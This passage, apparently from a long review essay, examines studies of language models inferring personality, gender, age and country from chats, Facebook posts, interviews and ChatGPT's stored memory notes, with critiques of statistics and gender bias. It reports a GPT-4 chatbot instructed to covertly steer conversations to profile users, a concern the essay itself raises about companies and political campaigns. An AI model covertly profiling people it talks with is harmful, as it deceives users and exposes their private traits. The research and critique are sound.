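Even the free-use condition was artificial, because people were using the chatbot for a study and not out of need. Peters and colleagues suspect that people with real needs would reveal more about their circumstances. *ChatGPT 4 and personality prediction*, an undated conference poster by Eslami, Cheetham and Valizadeh, describes a small test in which ChatGPT-4 scored what 36 people had typed into it over more than 12 weeks of ordinary use. The correlation was 0.40 for neuroticism and between 0.03 and 0.20 for the other traits, none of which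 was significant. The average of 0.19 is somewhat higher than the assistant's 0.12, but 36 people are far too few to show that the difference is real. Larger collections of real chats now exist, including the histories of 668 ChatGPT users that a team at ETH Zurich gathered, according to Euronews' *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (2026).

### Whether people minded

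Participants rated six aspects of the conversation from 1 to 7. The covert assessor did well, even though it kept steering the talk towards personality, which could easily have become tiresome. Its average rating for being pleasant was 5.8, compared with 6.0 for the acquaintance and 5.6 for the assistant. Participants found the assistant the least natural and least humanlike of the three, and rated its questions only 3.8, about two points lower than those of the other chatbots. The assistant scored highest only on the quality of its answers.

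According to the abstract, people found the assessor as natural, pleasant, engaging and humanlike as the acquaintance. That is roughly right for the people who could use the chatbot as they liked. Among those asked to have a conversation, the acquaintance scored 0.2 to 0.5 points higher on all six ratings. The published intervals imply that the difference in the rated quality of the chatbot's questions (6.3 for the acquaintance, 5.9 for the assessor) is larger than chance would normally produce. Covert assessment may make a chatbot worse to talk to, but the effect seems small.

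None of the six questions asked whether people had noticed that the chatbot was assessing them. People can enjoy a conversation and still suspect this, so the ratings don't show that the assessment stayed hidden. This matters because the authors worry that companies or political campaigns could use such chatbots to profile people unobtrusively. They recommend that artificial agents identify themselves and disclose what they infer.

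### Guided conversations with newer models

Newer studies are much smaller, and none of those below repeats the comparison of three chatbot instructions. The closest to the assessment condition is *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), which tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 33 people instead of the planned 100. Most participants were young, educated and comfortable with technology.

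Each participant had 20 short conversations, four for each trait. The chatbot opened each one with a set question, such as how the person keeps track of commitments or what happened when they last disagreed with someone. It could ask a follow-up if the answer was vague. A separate model read all 20 transcripts and gave each trait a score from 0 to 120, with instructions to give more weight to what people had done than to how they described themselves. The participants then took the IPIP-50, which has ten items per trait.

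The intervals in the table are calculated from the sample size. For comparison, the last column gives the average of the two assessment conditions from the 2024 experiment.

| Trait | Guided conversations, 2026 | 95% interval | Covert assessment, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.58 | 0.30 to 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Openness | 0.46 | 0.14 to 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Neuroticism | 0.44 | 0.11 to 0.68 | 0.55 |
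| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.09 to 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Agreeableness | 0.38 | 0.04 to 0.64 | 0.36 |

The averages are almost the same, at 0.46 and 0.44. This agreement is encouraging because the two results come from different teams using different models and questionnaires, but the intervals are too wide to tell whether the newer model did better or worse.

Some of the questions were also very direct. The researchers tried to avoid overlap with the IPIP-50, but one of their extraversion questions was how people feel about being the centre of attention, which an IPIP-50 item also covers. This may help explain why extraversion had the highest correlation of the five traits.

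Matšenas and colleagues also call the two methods' scores for conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism "statistically equivalent" because the average scores did not differ significantly. But with a sample of 33, a real difference can easily go undetected, and they acknowledge that the result for conscientiousness (p = 0.084) may reflect limited power. To show equivalence, they would have had to decide in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, then show that the true difference is very probably smaller. Even if the averages were equal, the scores for individuals could still differ, because errors for different people can cancel out.

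It is also unclear how much it matters that the conversation is live. A chatbot that adapts to the answers might learn more than a fixed list of questions would reveal, but the 2024 experiment can't separate the effect of good questions from that of good follow-ups. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, come closer to separating the two. They had a DeepSeek model interview 46 adults in writing for about an hour, with ten main questions and then three to five follow-ups tailored to each person's answers. GPT-5 read the transcripts and predicted Big Five scores, which the researchers divided into high and low.

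From the ten main answers alone, these labels matched the questionnaire 60% of the time. Adding the tailored follow-ups raised this to 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Twenty-six participants had also answered four fixed follow-up questions. For this group, the labels matched 63% of the time with the fixed questions and 62% with the tailored ones. Tailoring the questions brought no visible benefit for the Big Five, but it seemed to help GPT-5 guess people's type in Myers-Briggs, a popular system that sorts people into 16 categories.

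These percentages are hard to judge because always guessing "high" might have done as well on some traits. Su and colleagues separated high from low at a fixed score instead of the sample's midpoint, and GPT-5 did best on openness, for which high scores are common in such samples. They compared their other main predictions, about how people would answer moral and practical dilemmas, with those of a model that knew nothing about the person, and found that the interviews brought no reliable improvement. They report no such baseline for the Big Five, so their conclusion that interviews like these "elicit traits" has weak support for those five traits.

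A chatbot's questions may not need to be about personality to reveal it. For the dissertation *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance* (2026), Li reused transcripts of 133 people answering a chatbot's questions about their vocational interests. Supervised models and large language models both scored the transcripts for personality. The scores were about as reliable and valid as scores from questions designed to measure personality, and in some cases more valid.

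Predictions probably improve when people talk about themselves across a range of situations, whether or not the questions mention a trait. That would explain the apparent conflict between this result and the large advantage of the covert assessor. A question about which kinds of work someone enjoys still asks for preferences and reasons, while a getting-to-know-you chat can spend all fifteen turns on a favourite television series.

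### Why feeling accurately described is weak evidence

Matšenas and colleagues also showed the participants their results and asked how accurate they were. The average rating was about 4 out of 5 for every trait, and ratings did not differ significantly between the chatbot's scores and the questionnaire's. The researchers cite these ratings in support of using such conversations in dating, hiring and education. But people also give high accuracy ratings to descriptions that contain no information about them, which psychologists call the Barnum effect.

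The classic demonstration is by Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*. He gave 39 psychology students a personality test and, a week later, gave each a typed sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, and their 13 statements came largely from an astrology book. All but one of the students marked "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" as true. On a scale from 0 to 5, they gave the sketch an average of 4.3 for how well it revealed their character. They also rated the test highly. Even a student who accepted only five of the statements and gave the sketch a 2 gave the test a 4.

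Forer argued that a statement can be true of someone without distinguishing them from anyone else. Most people are sometimes critical of themselves, so their agreement with a statement saying so is not evidence that the test works. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviewed the experiments that followed. People accepted a general description more readily if it was favourable, and usually also if the researchers said it was written specifically for them. In one experiment, participants rated generic feedback as more accurate than their real results from an established personality inventory, although they recognised that it was less individual.

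A chatbot's profile easily meets both conditions, because it follows a long personal conversation and several of the models in earlier studies gave people overly favourable scores. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) found that positive responses made fictitious predictions seem more valid and more personal.

The comparison with Forer has limits, because five trait scores are more specific than his sketch. A very sociable person would probably object to a low extraversion score, and Dickson and Kelly note that people can often tell true from false feedback when it is specific. But many scores are near the middle or flattering, so people have little reason to object to them. A better test would show participants their own profile and a stranger's, and ask them to pick theirs. Random guessing would be right half the time, so a higher success rate would show that the profiles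 contain something individual.

People may also change how they see themselves after seeing a machine's assessment of them. In *ConvScale*, Qin, Meng and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot interview around a ten-item questionnaire on self-efficacy, the belief that one can cope with difficulties. The chatbot scored each item from the conversation. Across 18 participants, its overall scores correlated at 0.58 with the self-reports, but its item scores were much less consistent with each other than the self-reported ones, with a reliability of 0.60 compared with 0.85.

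The researchers then showed participants the items on which the two methods disagreed and asked for a final score. In 38 of 72 cases people chose the chatbot's score, and in 31 they kept their own. Some who switched said the interview had reminded them of abilities they had played down on the questionnaire, and others described the AI as more objective. Participants could see the chatbot's reasons and the passages it had relied on while they decided, so the results don't show who corrected a mistake and who was simply persuaded.

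## Real chatbot histories

Chatbot histories are harder to collect than tweets because they are stored in private accounts. But ChatGPT users can download their own, and several research teams have asked people to donate them. People started most of these conversations because they wanted help with something, so the text is uncontrolled, unlike chats written for an experiment.

### Classifiers trained on donated chats

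*Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) is the main personality study of real chatbot histories. The researchers, from ETH Zurich, collected 62,090 chats (an average of 93 per person) from 668 ChatGPT users in the US and the UK, who also took a standard personality test. They grouped the chats by purpose and fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict which of three classes a user belonged to on each trait. The classifiers did better than random guessing "in multiple cases", which implies that they did not in others.

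The abstract highlights extraversion, for which accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection. This is a relative gain, so a baseline of 33% would rise to 48%. The abstract gives neither the baseline nor the accuracy. With three classes, random guessing or always choosing the most common class should score at least a third, so the accuracy was probably at least 48%. Euronews gives 61% as the highest accuracy in the study. If that figure covers every type of chat, the accuracy for extraversion was at most 61% and its baseline at most 42%.

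If the three classes are the same size and both the test scores and the predictions are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.30 between them would put 42% of people in the right class. Getting 48% right would take a correlation of about 0.47, roughly what GPT-4 achieved when it covertly interviewed people. But Cögendez and colleagues tested five traits across different types of use, and the best of many noisy results usually looks better than it would in a new sample.

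Chats about relationships and personal reflection are also rare. They make up only 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations, according to the Italian news site stol.it, compared with 28.3% for practical guidance and 28.1% for improving or adapting texts. At that rate, 93 chats would include fewer than two. People who ask for relationship advice tend to describe how they behave with others, so these chats are probably closer to diary entries than to requests for recipes.

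News reports disagree about which traits the classifiers predicted best. Euronews names agreeableness and emotional stability, and says conscientiousness was difficult to predict. RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) names extraversion and neuroticism. Both could be right if one report ranked traits by raw accuracy, which can easily be high when most people fall into the same class, and the other by improvement over the baseline. Both say longer histories gave better predictions.

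The study's supervised model predicted personality better than chance in some cases, which is evidence that chat histories contain some information about personality. This is a much weaker result than RBC-Ukraine's description of a chat history as sufficient for an accurate psychological profile. Both headlines also give the impression that a chatbot can already make these predictions, but the study provides no direct evidence on whether a general-purpose model can do so with zero-shot prompting. Earlier comparisons also leave this unresolved. On the student essays, GPT-3.5 did as well as a fine-tuned RoBERTa, but on the Kent State interviews, RoBERTa's best results beat GPT-5 mini's on all five traits.

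### Inferring country, gender and age without training

The closest zero-shot evidence is about demographics. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Zaman and Garimella had Llama 3.3 flag messages in which people stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or background, then removed those messages. The same model read the rest and, with no labelled examples, wrote a brief explanation before predicting each person's country, gender and age bracket.

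The researchers compared it with XGBoost, a supervised model they trained on word frequencies, topics and writing style. The table also shows the score a program would get by giving everyone the most common answer. Weighted F1 is the average of the groups' F1 scores, with larger groups counting more.

| | Country | Gender | Age bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, most common answer | 43% | 66% | 40% |
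| Accuracy, Llama | 81% | 76% | 52% |
| Weighted F1, most common answer | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Weighted F1, XGBoost | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Weighted F1, Llama | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

Llama clearly beat the supervised model on country and gender, but barely on age. Some clues to country are obvious. Brazil, for example, is the only one of the four countries where people mostly write in Portuguese. It is also unclear whether the messages still contained place names. The paper's introduction describes removing them, but its methods section describes the removal as part of a separate audit that did not change the text Llama read. If the names were still there, some of the country results are less impressive than they look.

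A small part of a history was often enough to identify a person's country or gender. From the first 5% of each person's messages, Llama got 59% of the countries and 73% of the genders right. It got 43% of the age groups right, only slightly better than always choosing 25 to 34. More text did not always help. Llama identified 94% of the Brazilians from the first quarter of their histories but 81% from the full histories.

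Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of Llama's explanations and found four recurring stereotypes. The model took technical subjects as a sign of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and contemporary interests as a sign of youth. Its errors mostly fit these stereotypes. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. In 113 of its 200 errors on country, it guessed the United States or the United Kingdom.

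The paper overstates this last pattern in places. According to its discussion, Llama misclassified about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis as American or British. That would be about 140 people, but Llama placed only 113 people from all four countries in the US or the UK. The published precision for India implies that Llama also placed about 60 people from the other countries in India, and many of them may have been Pakistanis.

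A model's explanation is also not a reliable record of how it reached its answer. The lopsided errors make the stereotypes a plausible cause, but a more direct test would compare the error rate for women who write about programming with the rate for women who don't.

### How much carries over to personality

Ordinary chats contain personal material. Before removing anything, Zaman and Garimella used Llama to label 1.24 million messages for twenty kinds of personal information, a scheme adapted from Cögendez and colleagues. They found personal information in 34.5% of the messages, most commonly about work and education. About 12% of these, or roughly one in 25 messages overall, were about mental state, personality or mood. This is probably an overestimate, because they instructed Llama to assume that people's questions were about themselves.

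Personal information appeared throughout the histories, with 52% of the flagged messages in the first half and 48% in the second. A longer history therefore gives a model more personal information to use, which fits the reports that Cögendez's classifiers improved with longer histories.

The demographic study also shows that a general-purpose model can combine clues from months of chats without training for the task. This ability would help in judging personality, but the model could again rely on stereotypes, such as rating programmers as introverted and people who write poems as open to experience. If those stereotypes were partly true, they would raise the correlation with self-reports, but the model would make its largest errors on sociable programmers and conventional poets.

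The scores themselves do not apply to personality. A person's country has a definite answer, and a single mention of a local exam or currency can reveal it. Extraversion is a matter of degree, the questionnaire measures it with error, and few requests for help reveal it so clearly. Even among demographic and social characteristics, the less concrete ones were harder to predict. Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian participants. The best F1 score from any of these sources was 0.90 for gender, 0.83 for religion and 0.78 for education, but only 0.52 for voting preference, which is probably the closest to a psychological characteristic. ChatGPT histories gave the best results for voting preference, education and age, while searches worked better for gender, religion and income.

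Demographic guesses can also pass for judgements of personality. Suppose that women average 0.4 standard deviations higher than men on neuroticism. In a sample with this study's mix of men and women, gender would then correlate at about 0.19 with neuroticism. Llama's gender labels correlated at about 0.49 with the real ones, ignoring unusable answers. A model that guessed gender this well, and used nothing else, would produce neuroticism scores that correlated at about 0.09 (0.19 × 0.49) with the real ones. That is not far below the average of 0.12 that Peters and colleagues found when people chatted with GPT-4 as an ordinary assistant. Researchers who study personality in real histories therefore have to check whether their correlations hold within each gender and age group, as Peters and Matz did with Facebook posts.

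### What ChatGPT stores about its users

ChatGPT also writes descriptions of its users in normal use. Its memory feature saves short notes from conversations for use in later answers. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied these notes in the donated histories of 80 people, mostly from Europe and the United States. They found 2,050 notes in the histories of 65 of the participants.

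The researchers found no explicit request for 96% of the entries ChatGPT had saved. They searched for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory". The examples they list are all in English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the researchers may have missed some requests.

The researchers had GPT-4o check each entry for seven categories of mental content, taken from research on how people understand other minds. It classed 52% of the entries as psychological, meaning they fit at least one category. Two of the researchers labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-4o 93% of the time on average. The table gives the share of psychological entries in each category, and an entry can belong to more than one.

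| Category | Share | What one such entry recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Desires | 73% | wanting to make meaningful changes in life |
| Intentions | 16% | wanting to work on self-regulation |
| Emotions | 14% | feeling lonely at times despite having friends and family |
| Beliefs | 11% | relying on ChatGPT's advice because doctors are hard to reach |
| Knowledge | 7% | learning what a Gantt chart is |
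| Perceptions | 7% | finding that marijuana helps with slowing down |
| Non-literal language | 2% | comparing one's hair to a basket of bananas |

Some of these entries are intimate, but few are personality assessments. "Psychological" here covers topics from loneliness to project-management charts, and the Big Five were not among the categories. Dash and colleagues place most of the entries between passing states and lasting traits, because goals and plans can persist for years without describing a person's general character. Goals can even be misleading evidence of traits, since somebody who wants to become more organised may be conscientious, or may be asking for help because they are not.

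The study tested whether the entries matched the conversations. The abstract says that 84% of them are directly grounded in what the user wrote. This is weak evidence, because the methods section defines the measure as the share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's text, which here includes the whole history and earlier entries. A long history contains most common words anyway. GPT-4o's judgements are more informative. It classified 77% of the entries as stated in or paraphrased from the user's history, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported.

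In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. The guess is reasonable, but the user might have been choosing music for someone else. Some entries that GPT-4o marked as unsupported may have come from uploaded files, which it could not access.

An entry can match the conversation perfectly and still describe the person poorly. Dash and colleagues had no questionnaire scores to compare the entries with, so their results don't show whether someone could predict personality from ChatGPT's memory. A larger audit, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), covered 7,051 entries from 766 users, but it dealt with the privacy of health information and rated 3.6% of the entries as a high or extreme risk.

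Press coverage made the memory study sound more like a personality study than it was. Tech Times UK at least hedged its headline, *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026). InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026) ("ChatGPT compiles a psychological profile of every user") describes the 52% as entries with detailed psychological characteristics, but many contained only a preference or a plan, and 15 of the 80 participants had no entries in the data. InternetUA also notes that in January 2026, after the researchers had collected their data, OpenAI introduced a new memory system that can summarise what it has stored. The old entries may therefore not reflect what ChatGPT stores now.

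### The missing zero-shot test

The only known zero-shot personality test on real chat histories is in the small conference poster by Eslami and colleagues. It found one significant correlation, for neuroticism (p = 0.015). If the tests of the five traits were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 7% of the time. GPT-4's scores also failed to separate some of the traits. Those for extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness had correlations of up to 0.65 with one another.

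The poster also reports that predictions were more accurate for people who rated themselves as more conscientious, perhaps because they write more consistently, but 36 people are too few to make this comparison reliable. GPT-4 also overestimated low scores and underestimated high ones. Any predictions that are only weakly related to the real scores tend to do this, because they stay near their own average whether a person's real score is high or low.

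In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues surveyed 168 people about their attachment style, meaning how secure or anxious they feel in close relationships, and collected 19,930 messages from their ChatGPT histories. They tested whether attachment style predicts how people use the chatbot, not whether a model can infer attachment style from what people type.

Cögendez and colleagues already have the data for a proper test, with chat histories and personality scores for 668 people. That is enough to estimate a correlation of 0.12 to within about 0.08, which would distinguish it from both zero and the 0.31 that GPT-4 reached on Facebook posts. If the participants' consent allows it, the team could run an open model on its own computers, so that no private chats would have to go to an AI company.

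## Which traits, and whose, are read more accurately

An average correlation can hide large differences between traits and between groups of people. A model might judge extraversion well but be useless for conscientiousness, or it might rank people well while rating women and men by different standards.

### The five traits compared

The table gives zero-shot correlations with self-reports for openness (O), conscientiousness (C), extraversion (E), agreeableness (A) and neuroticism (N). The Facebook results come from Peters and Matz and from Marengo and colleagues, the essay and tweet results from Piastra and Catellani, and the interview results from Zhu and colleagues. The first three chatbot rows come from Peters and colleagues. Each averages the study's two groups of users, and the sample sizes are estimated from the published confidence intervals. The last row comes from the 2026 study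 by Matšenas and colleagues. Each group of people appears only once, even if several models scored the same texts.

| Text | Model | People | Questionnaire | O | C | E | A | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts, English | GPT-4 | 1,000 | IPIP, 100 items | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Facebook posts, Italian | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,214 | TIPI, 10 items | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
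| Student essays | GPT-4o | 2,347 | varied by year | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Tweets | GPT-4o | 294 | BFI-10 | −0.04 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Interviews | GPT-5 mini | 518 | BFI-10 | −0.03 | 0.16 | −0.09 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Chatbot, covert assessor | GPT-4 | about 195 | BFI-2, 60 items | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Chatbot, acquaintance | GPT-4 | about 190 | BFI-2, 60 items | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
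| Chatbot, assistant | GPT-4 | 179 | BFI-2, 60 items | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Chatbot, set questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | IPIP, 50 items | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

No single trait is always read most accurately. Neuroticism has the highest correlation in the tweets and the lowest in the Italian posts. Openness has the highest correlation in the English Facebook posts, but its correlation in the tweets is about zero. Conscientiousness is the only trait with a correlation clearly above zero in the interviews, yet it has the lowest correlation in four other rows of the table.

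The trait averages across the nine rows differ little, from 0.22 for openness and conscientiousness to 0.26 for neuroticism. The row averages range from about zero to 0.46, so the kind of text a model reads seems to matter much more than which trait it judges.

Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, measures how far the rows agree on the order of the traits. It is 1 if they all give the same order. For m rows and five traits, the formula is

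W = 12S / (m² × (5³ − 5))

S is calculated by ranking the traits from 1 to 5 in each row, adding up each trait's ranks, and summing the squared distances of these totals from their average. With unrounded figures, the totals are 23 for neuroticism, 24.5 for extraversion, 25 for openness, 28.5 for agreeableness and 34 for conscientiousness. Their average is 27, so S is 77.5 and W is 0.10. Nine random orders would give a W of 0.11 on average.

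The interview row is the least trustworthy because that pooled dataset may have problems. Without it, W rises to 0.21, which random orders would still reach about one time in six. Extraversion and neuroticism then average 0.29 and conscientiousness 0.23, which weakly suggests that conscientiousness is harder to judge from most texts.

Some differences within a single study are too large to be chance, such as the gap between neuroticism and openness in the tweets, but others could be chance. Peters and Matz found no significant difference between traits in GPT-4's results on Facebook posts. On the same posts, GPT-3.5 was most accurate for agreeableness, and both models were least accurate for conscientiousness.

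In the ratings that Connelly and Ones collected, extraversion had the highest correlation of the four traits in the earlier table, whether the judges were family, friends, colleagues or strangers. Language models don't consistently read extraversion best.

### Why the order might change with the text

One explanation comes from Funder's realistic accuracy model, the four-step model described in the first section. Each step depends on the one before it, so even perfect interpretation can't produce an accurate judgment if the evidence is missing.

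Suppose, for example, that a model judges extraversion only by how many exclamation marks people use. If exclamation marks correlate at 0.3 with self-reported extraversion and at 0.8 with the model's ratings, the ratings will correlate with self-reported extraversion at 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, provided nothing else links them. Even a model that followed the exclamation marks perfectly would reach only 0.30. Two models whose ratings each correlated at 0.8 with exclamation marks would correlate with each other at 0.64. The Italian Facebook study also found that models agreed with each other much more than with the self-reports.

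*Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) comes close to testing only how well models notice and interpret evidence, because the researchers made sure the text contained plenty of it. The experiment started with the questionnaire answers of 290 real people. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's answers and some biographical details into a portrait of about 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 then played that person in a 24-part life-story interview, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled in the questionnaire from the interview alone.

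The questionnaire measured HEXACO, a six-trait system related to the Big Five. The recovered scores correlated with the real ones at 0.75 on average, ranging from 0.68 for conscientiousness to 0.83 for extraversion. Scoring the portraits directly gave 0.88. No sentence in the interviews closely matched the wording of a questionnaire item.

Even conscientiousness was read far more accurately here than any trait in the table, so current models can evidently interpret evidence of personality when a text is full of it. Wigler and colleagues give an overall correlation of 0.415 for the real streams of thought in the study by Wright and colleagues, but they point out that the two figures measure different things. A model with a portrait to follow can work the person's traits into almost every answer, whereas real people often talk about something else.

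Simine Vazire's self–other knowledge asymmetry model describes which traits people judge better in themselves and which traits others judge better. People are better judges of their own neuroticism, because others can see sociable behaviour but not private worry. Others may be better judges of traits such as intellect, because people like to think well of themselves. When researchers compare a language model's ratings with self-reports, the self-report is therefore a good standard for neuroticism, but the text may contain little evidence of it. For flattering traits, the language model's rating may differ from the self-report and still be right.

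Accuracy also depends on whether the situation brings out the trait. Extraverts and introverts behave more differently at a party than when filling out a tax form. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that questions designed to bring out a particular trait led to better scores because the answers contained more relevant material.

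### Checking the explanations against the results

Extraversion and openness should be easier to infer from social media posts than conscientiousness and neuroticism. People post about parties, films and opinions, but seldom about whether they finished their paperwork, and many hide their worries from acquaintances who might read their posts.

Both Facebook studies fit this pattern. Extraversion and openness had the two highest correlations in the Italian posts, and also for GPT-4 on the English posts, allowing for a tie with agreeableness. Marengo and colleagues also found that the models' scores for these two traits changed least from one year's posts to the next, with correlations between years of 0.60 for openness and 0.57 for extraversion, compared with 0.46 for neuroticism and 0.44 for conscientiousness. They cite Vazire's model to explain why the more visible traits did better. On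 the English posts, extra updates stopped helping with conscientiousness sooner than with the other traits, perhaps because later posts contained no new kind of evidence about it.

The tweets do not fit this pattern, since neuroticism had the highest correlation there and openness had none. The correlation for extraversion may have been lowered because these Twitter users were unusually similar in that trait, and people who differ less are harder to rank. The standard deviation of their self-reports was 0.64 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.90 in the large internet sample from the section on interviews. But their openness scores varied almost as much as usual (0.60 compared with 0.66), so a narrow range cannot explain why GPT-4o failed on openness.

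Requests to a chatbot assistant show how polite and considerate someone is, but they give people little occasion to be sociable, organised or anxious. Agreeableness should therefore be read most accurately, and it was, at 0.20. The margin of error is about 0.15 either way, so that result alone proves little.

The covert assessor provides a better test because the researchers assigned people to the chatbots at random. If agreeableness shows without questions, asking them should improve its prediction least. The table gives the difference between the assessor's correlations and the assistant's.

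| Trait | Assistant | Covert assessor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Neuroticism | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Openness | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Agreeableness | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Agreeableness gained the least and extraversion the most. The gap between their gains is a little larger than chance would normally produce, but picking out the largest and smallest of five gains makes it look more convincing than it is.

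The large gain for extraversion doesn't fit the simplest version of Vazire's account, in which extraversion is easy for outsiders to see. It is easy to see at a party, but someone typing alone to a chatbot has no one to socialize with. A trait's visibility must also depend on the situation.

Neuroticism fits the account better. When a chatbot asks people about their worries, it gets its evidence from the people who know those worries best. Similarly, in Connelly and Ones's data, relatives judged emotional stability far better than strangers did.

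In the Kent State interviews, the correlation for neuroticism was −0.03, although the questions about stress and coping should have suited that trait too. This may be because most people talk about fear when asked about a frightening event, so calm people can sound as anxious as nervous ones. The opening question, about what people did the day before, left them freer to describe their habits, which might explain why conscientiousness was predicted more accurately.

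The results for single questionnaire items make this explanation less convincing. In their 2025 study of the same interviews, Zhu and colleagues had three models estimate people's answers to each item. "Has an active imagination" was among the better-predicted items, but the estimates for "has few artistic interests" correlated negatively with people's answers for all three models. Both items measure openness, so the correlation for the whole trait can be near zero even when models have some success on half of it. The estimates for "is outgoing, sociable" also correlated negatively for every model. Missing evidence should produce correlations around zero, not consistently negative ones, so something else must have gone wrong, either in how the models interpreted the interviews or in the data.

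Explanations like these are flexible enough to fit most results after the fact. In a stricter test, readers would judge how much evidence a set of texts contains about each trait before any language model scores the texts. If Funder's model is right, those judgements should predict which traits the language model scores accurately.

### Women and men on Facebook

Peters and Matz also tested whether accuracy depended on who wrote the posts. Their sample had about 630 women and 370 men, and they split the users into two age groups at the median age. The table shows the differences between groups, measured in standard deviations and calculated from the published test statistics. A dash marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

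| Trait | Women minus men, self-report | Women minus men, GPT-4 | Older minus younger, self-report | Older minus younger, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | – | 0.18 | 0.19 | – |
| Conscientiousness | – | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Extraversion | – | 0.48 | – | – |
| Agreeableness | 0.15 | 0.89 | – | 0.28 |
| Neuroticism | 0.43 | – | −0.21 | −0.28 |

GPT-4 rated women higher than men on four traits. In the self-reports, women scored higher on only one of these, agreeableness, and by a much smaller margin. The only substantial difference in the self-reports was that women described themselves as more neurotic, and GPT-4's ratings did not show this. GPT-3.5's ratings followed the same pattern.

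These gaps explain why the models made larger errors for men on some traits. GPT-4 rated the whole sample too low on agreeableness and conscientiousness, so its higher ratings for women were closer to their self-reports than its ratings for men were. It rated people too high on extraversion, so its higher ratings for women made the errors larger for them. It also rated people too high on neuroticism, and the errors were larger for men because they had reported less neuroticism than women but received similar scores from the model.

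None of this has to affect how well a model ranks women among women or men among men, since adding the same amount to every woman's score leaves their order unchanged. Peters and Matz found no significant difference between the correlations for women and for men, but their test was not very sensitive. With groups of this size, correlations near 0.3 would have to differ by about 0.12 for the difference to be significant.

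If a woman and a man rate themselves as equally agreeable, and scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for both genders, GPT-4 would rate the woman 0.84 standard deviations higher on average. This difference varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.34, so GPT-4 would rate the woman as more agreeable almost three times in four. An employer who used such scores to rank male and female applicants together would favour women on this trait, even if the model ranked applicants equally well within each gender.

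This is not visible in the overall correlation. Gender accounts for only about 15% of the variation in GPT-4's agreeableness scores, which helps explain why standardising the scores within each gender barely changed the correlations.

The cause is unclear. The prompt did not mention gender, but posts often reveal it. The model may have applied a stereotype, as Llama seems to have done when guessing the gender of ChatGPT users. Women may also write warmer posts than equally agreeable men. Researchers could separate these explanations by changing only the clues to gender in posts. For example, if a rating rose when "my wife" was changed to "my husband", the warmth of the writing could not explain the increase.

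The evidence that the predictions are more accurate for younger people is weaker than the abstract suggests. GPT-4's errors did not differ by age on any trait. GPT-3.5 made larger errors for older users on openness and conscientiousness, but smaller ones on agreeableness. "Older" here means older than the median in a sample with an average age of 24, so these results provide little evidence about people in their fifties or sixties.

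### Groups in the chatbot experiment

Peters and colleagues combined all six kinds of conversation and compared the accuracy of GPT-4's scores by gender, age, race, education and income. They did this for each of five traits, which made 25 comparisons of average errors and 25 of correlations.

Seven of the differences in error were significant, when chance alone would produce one or two. All seven were small, no more than about a third of a point on the five-point scale. GPT-4 underestimated conscientiousness by 1.18 points for people above the median age of 36 and by 0.87 for the others. It underestimated neuroticism more for the younger people, by 1.75 points compared with 1.40 for the older people.

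These two results don't necessarily come from assumptions about age. In the Facebook sample, older users rated themselves as more conscientious and less neurotic. If that was also true here, a model whose scores respond only weakly to differences between people would miss part of both age differences. It would underestimate older people most on conscientiousness and younger people most on neuroticism.

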